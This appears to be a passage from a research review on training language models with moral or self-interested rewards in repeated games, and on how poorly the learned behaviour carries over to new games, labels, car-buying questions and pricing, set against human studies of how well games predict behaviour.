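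In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the payoff table and the previous round, with the two moves labeled "action1" and "action2". They trained several versions with different rewards. A selfish version received its own points, a utilitarian version received the sum of both players' points, and a rule-following version lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

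The selfish version learned to defect, the rule-following version to keep the rule, and the utilitarian version to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues then tested them on four other games, including the stag hunt and Battle of the Sexes, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The rule-following version almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games.

The utilitarian version learned the move that maximizes the players' total score in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not learn to maximize the total in general. In one of the new games, each player gets 4 points if both choose the move that had meant defection, and 1 if both choose the move that had meant cooperation. A model that maximized the total would choose the defection move, for 8 points instead of 2. The utilitarian version chose the cooperation move, as it did in every game.

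Further checks suggest that the models may have learned something even narrower, which is to pick a particular label or position. When the researchers restored the original labels with their meanings swapped, the selfish version appeared highly moral and the others appeared worse, because each kept choosing the label it had learned. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect on the selfish version. The test with new labels did not rule out such a shortcut, because "action3" always stood for cooperation and came first in numerical order, as "action1" had.

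The learned behavior also weakened as the prompt became less like a payoff table. In one test, the models chose between cleaning a shared home with a flatmate and leaving the flatmate to do it alone. In another, the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma but gave no payoffs. The models still tended to choose as they had been trained to, but their choices became closer to random. Dong and colleagues found the same weakness in models without special training.

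An and Du (2026) object in *MoralReason* that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had generalized. The label-swapping results support this objection. An and Du also say that an earlier version of a study by Lu and colleagues was likewise limited to games, but that study also included tests on moral dilemmas and price setting.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to cars and prices

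Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. Each version studied 400 worked examples that calculated the best strategy for a particular kind of player. One kind cares only about its own expected payoff. The other is a moral player that maximizes

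(1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy).

The second term represents Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, giving the two terms equal weight. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with these weights would cooperate unless it was certain that its partner would cooperate, in which case both moves would be equally good.

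The table shows average cooperation rates in six versions of the game. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with 112 participants.

| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Trained to be self-interested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained to be moral | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The training clearly changed how GPT-4o replied to cooperation. But the self-interested version cooperated every time it moved first, contrary to its stated beliefs. In one version of the game, those beliefs implied an average of about 28 points for cooperating and 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too many cases in which cooperating first was the best choice. If so, the model learned a pattern in the example answers instead of how to calculate the best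 choice.

The self-interested version also was not consistently selfish in two other simple games. In a trust game, it returned money to its partner 55% of the time, although keeping it always paid more. It returned money more often when it could gain more by keeping it. In an ultimatum game, it never accepted an unequal offer of 15 points when refusing left it with 10.

Lu and colleagues then asked the models about a situation less like the training game, in which self-driving cars must either sacrifice their passengers or kill a larger number of pedestrians. All three versions, including untrained GPT-4o, said every time that sacrificing the passengers was the moral choice, so this question couldn't reveal any effect of training.

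The two versions did differ on questions about which car to buy. On a scale from 0 to 100, the self-interested version rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 87.5 if the passenger beside it was a coworker, but at only 20 if it was a family member. With a family member in the car, it also rated its willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers at 0. The moral version rated the car that saves the most lives at 67 with a coworker and 66 with a family member, similar to the 71 and 66 given by GPT-4o without this training. Training on the dilemma therefore changed the self-interested version's answers on a very different topic, but self-interest doesn't explain the change.

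In the last test, two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The Nash equilibrium price was 1.47, and the price that would maximize the two sellers' combined profit was 1.93. Cooperation between the sellers here means keeping prices high, which hurts their customers. When the prompt emphasized long-term profit, all three versions charged more than 1.47. Untrained GPT-4o charged the most and the moral version the least. When the prompt encouraged competition, the moral version often charged less than 1.47.

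Choices in the prisoner's dilemma would have predicted these prices poorly. Untrained GPT-4o and the moral version both cooperated in most dilemmas, yet their prices were at opposite ends of the range. The self-interested version, which never returned cooperation in the dilemma, had prices between theirs.

The formula used in training doesn't predict the moral version's low prices either. A seller who asks what would happen if both sellers set the same price should favor 1.93, so a moral player should charge more than a purely self-interested one, but the moral version charged less. It may have associated the moral language of its training with fair dealing toward customers, who don't appear in the formula. Each pairing had only three runs per prompt, so the price differences are tentative.

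### Which games carry over

The choice of training game may matter a lot. *Pedagogical Games* trained models only on numerical games with no moral language, then tested them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only in models trained on repeated public goods games. Training on two-player reciprocity games, which most studies use to measure cooperation, did not carry over. The environments also had to suit the model's ability.

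This fits *The Memory Curse*, in which training on a public goods game also made Mistral-7B fully cooperative in a trust game. One possible reason is that a simple rule, such as copying the partner's last move, can solve a two-player game but is of little use when many agents act at once. If the same is true of measurement, researchers who want to predict group behavior should start with group games.

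### How well games predict what people do

Even people's behavior is difficult to predict from how they play games. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) notes that people rarely keep all the money in the dictator game. The economists Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that such results may overstate how generous people are in everyday life, partly because participants know researchers are watching.

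In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in several games with their behavior outside the laboratory and with their own reports of past behavior. Their choices in the games explained both poorly. This result is less encouraging than the research cited by Li and Shirado, which found a correlation.

Games have predicted behavior better when they resembled a problem the participants faced in daily life. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) found that fishers who gave more in a public goods game exploited their shared fishing grounds less. In Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi and colleagues (2010) found that groups with more members who cooperated when others did managed their shared forests better.

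But a similar subject does not always make a game predictive. In 2012, Jan Stoop, Charles Noussair and Daan van Soest set up a social dilemma at a fishing pond, where groups earned more money if their members caught fewer fish. The recreational fishers did not cooperate at all, unlike participants in typical laboratory games. Further experiments ruled out the type of participant and the location as explanations. The difference came from the activity itself, because participants had to stop fishing to cooperate.
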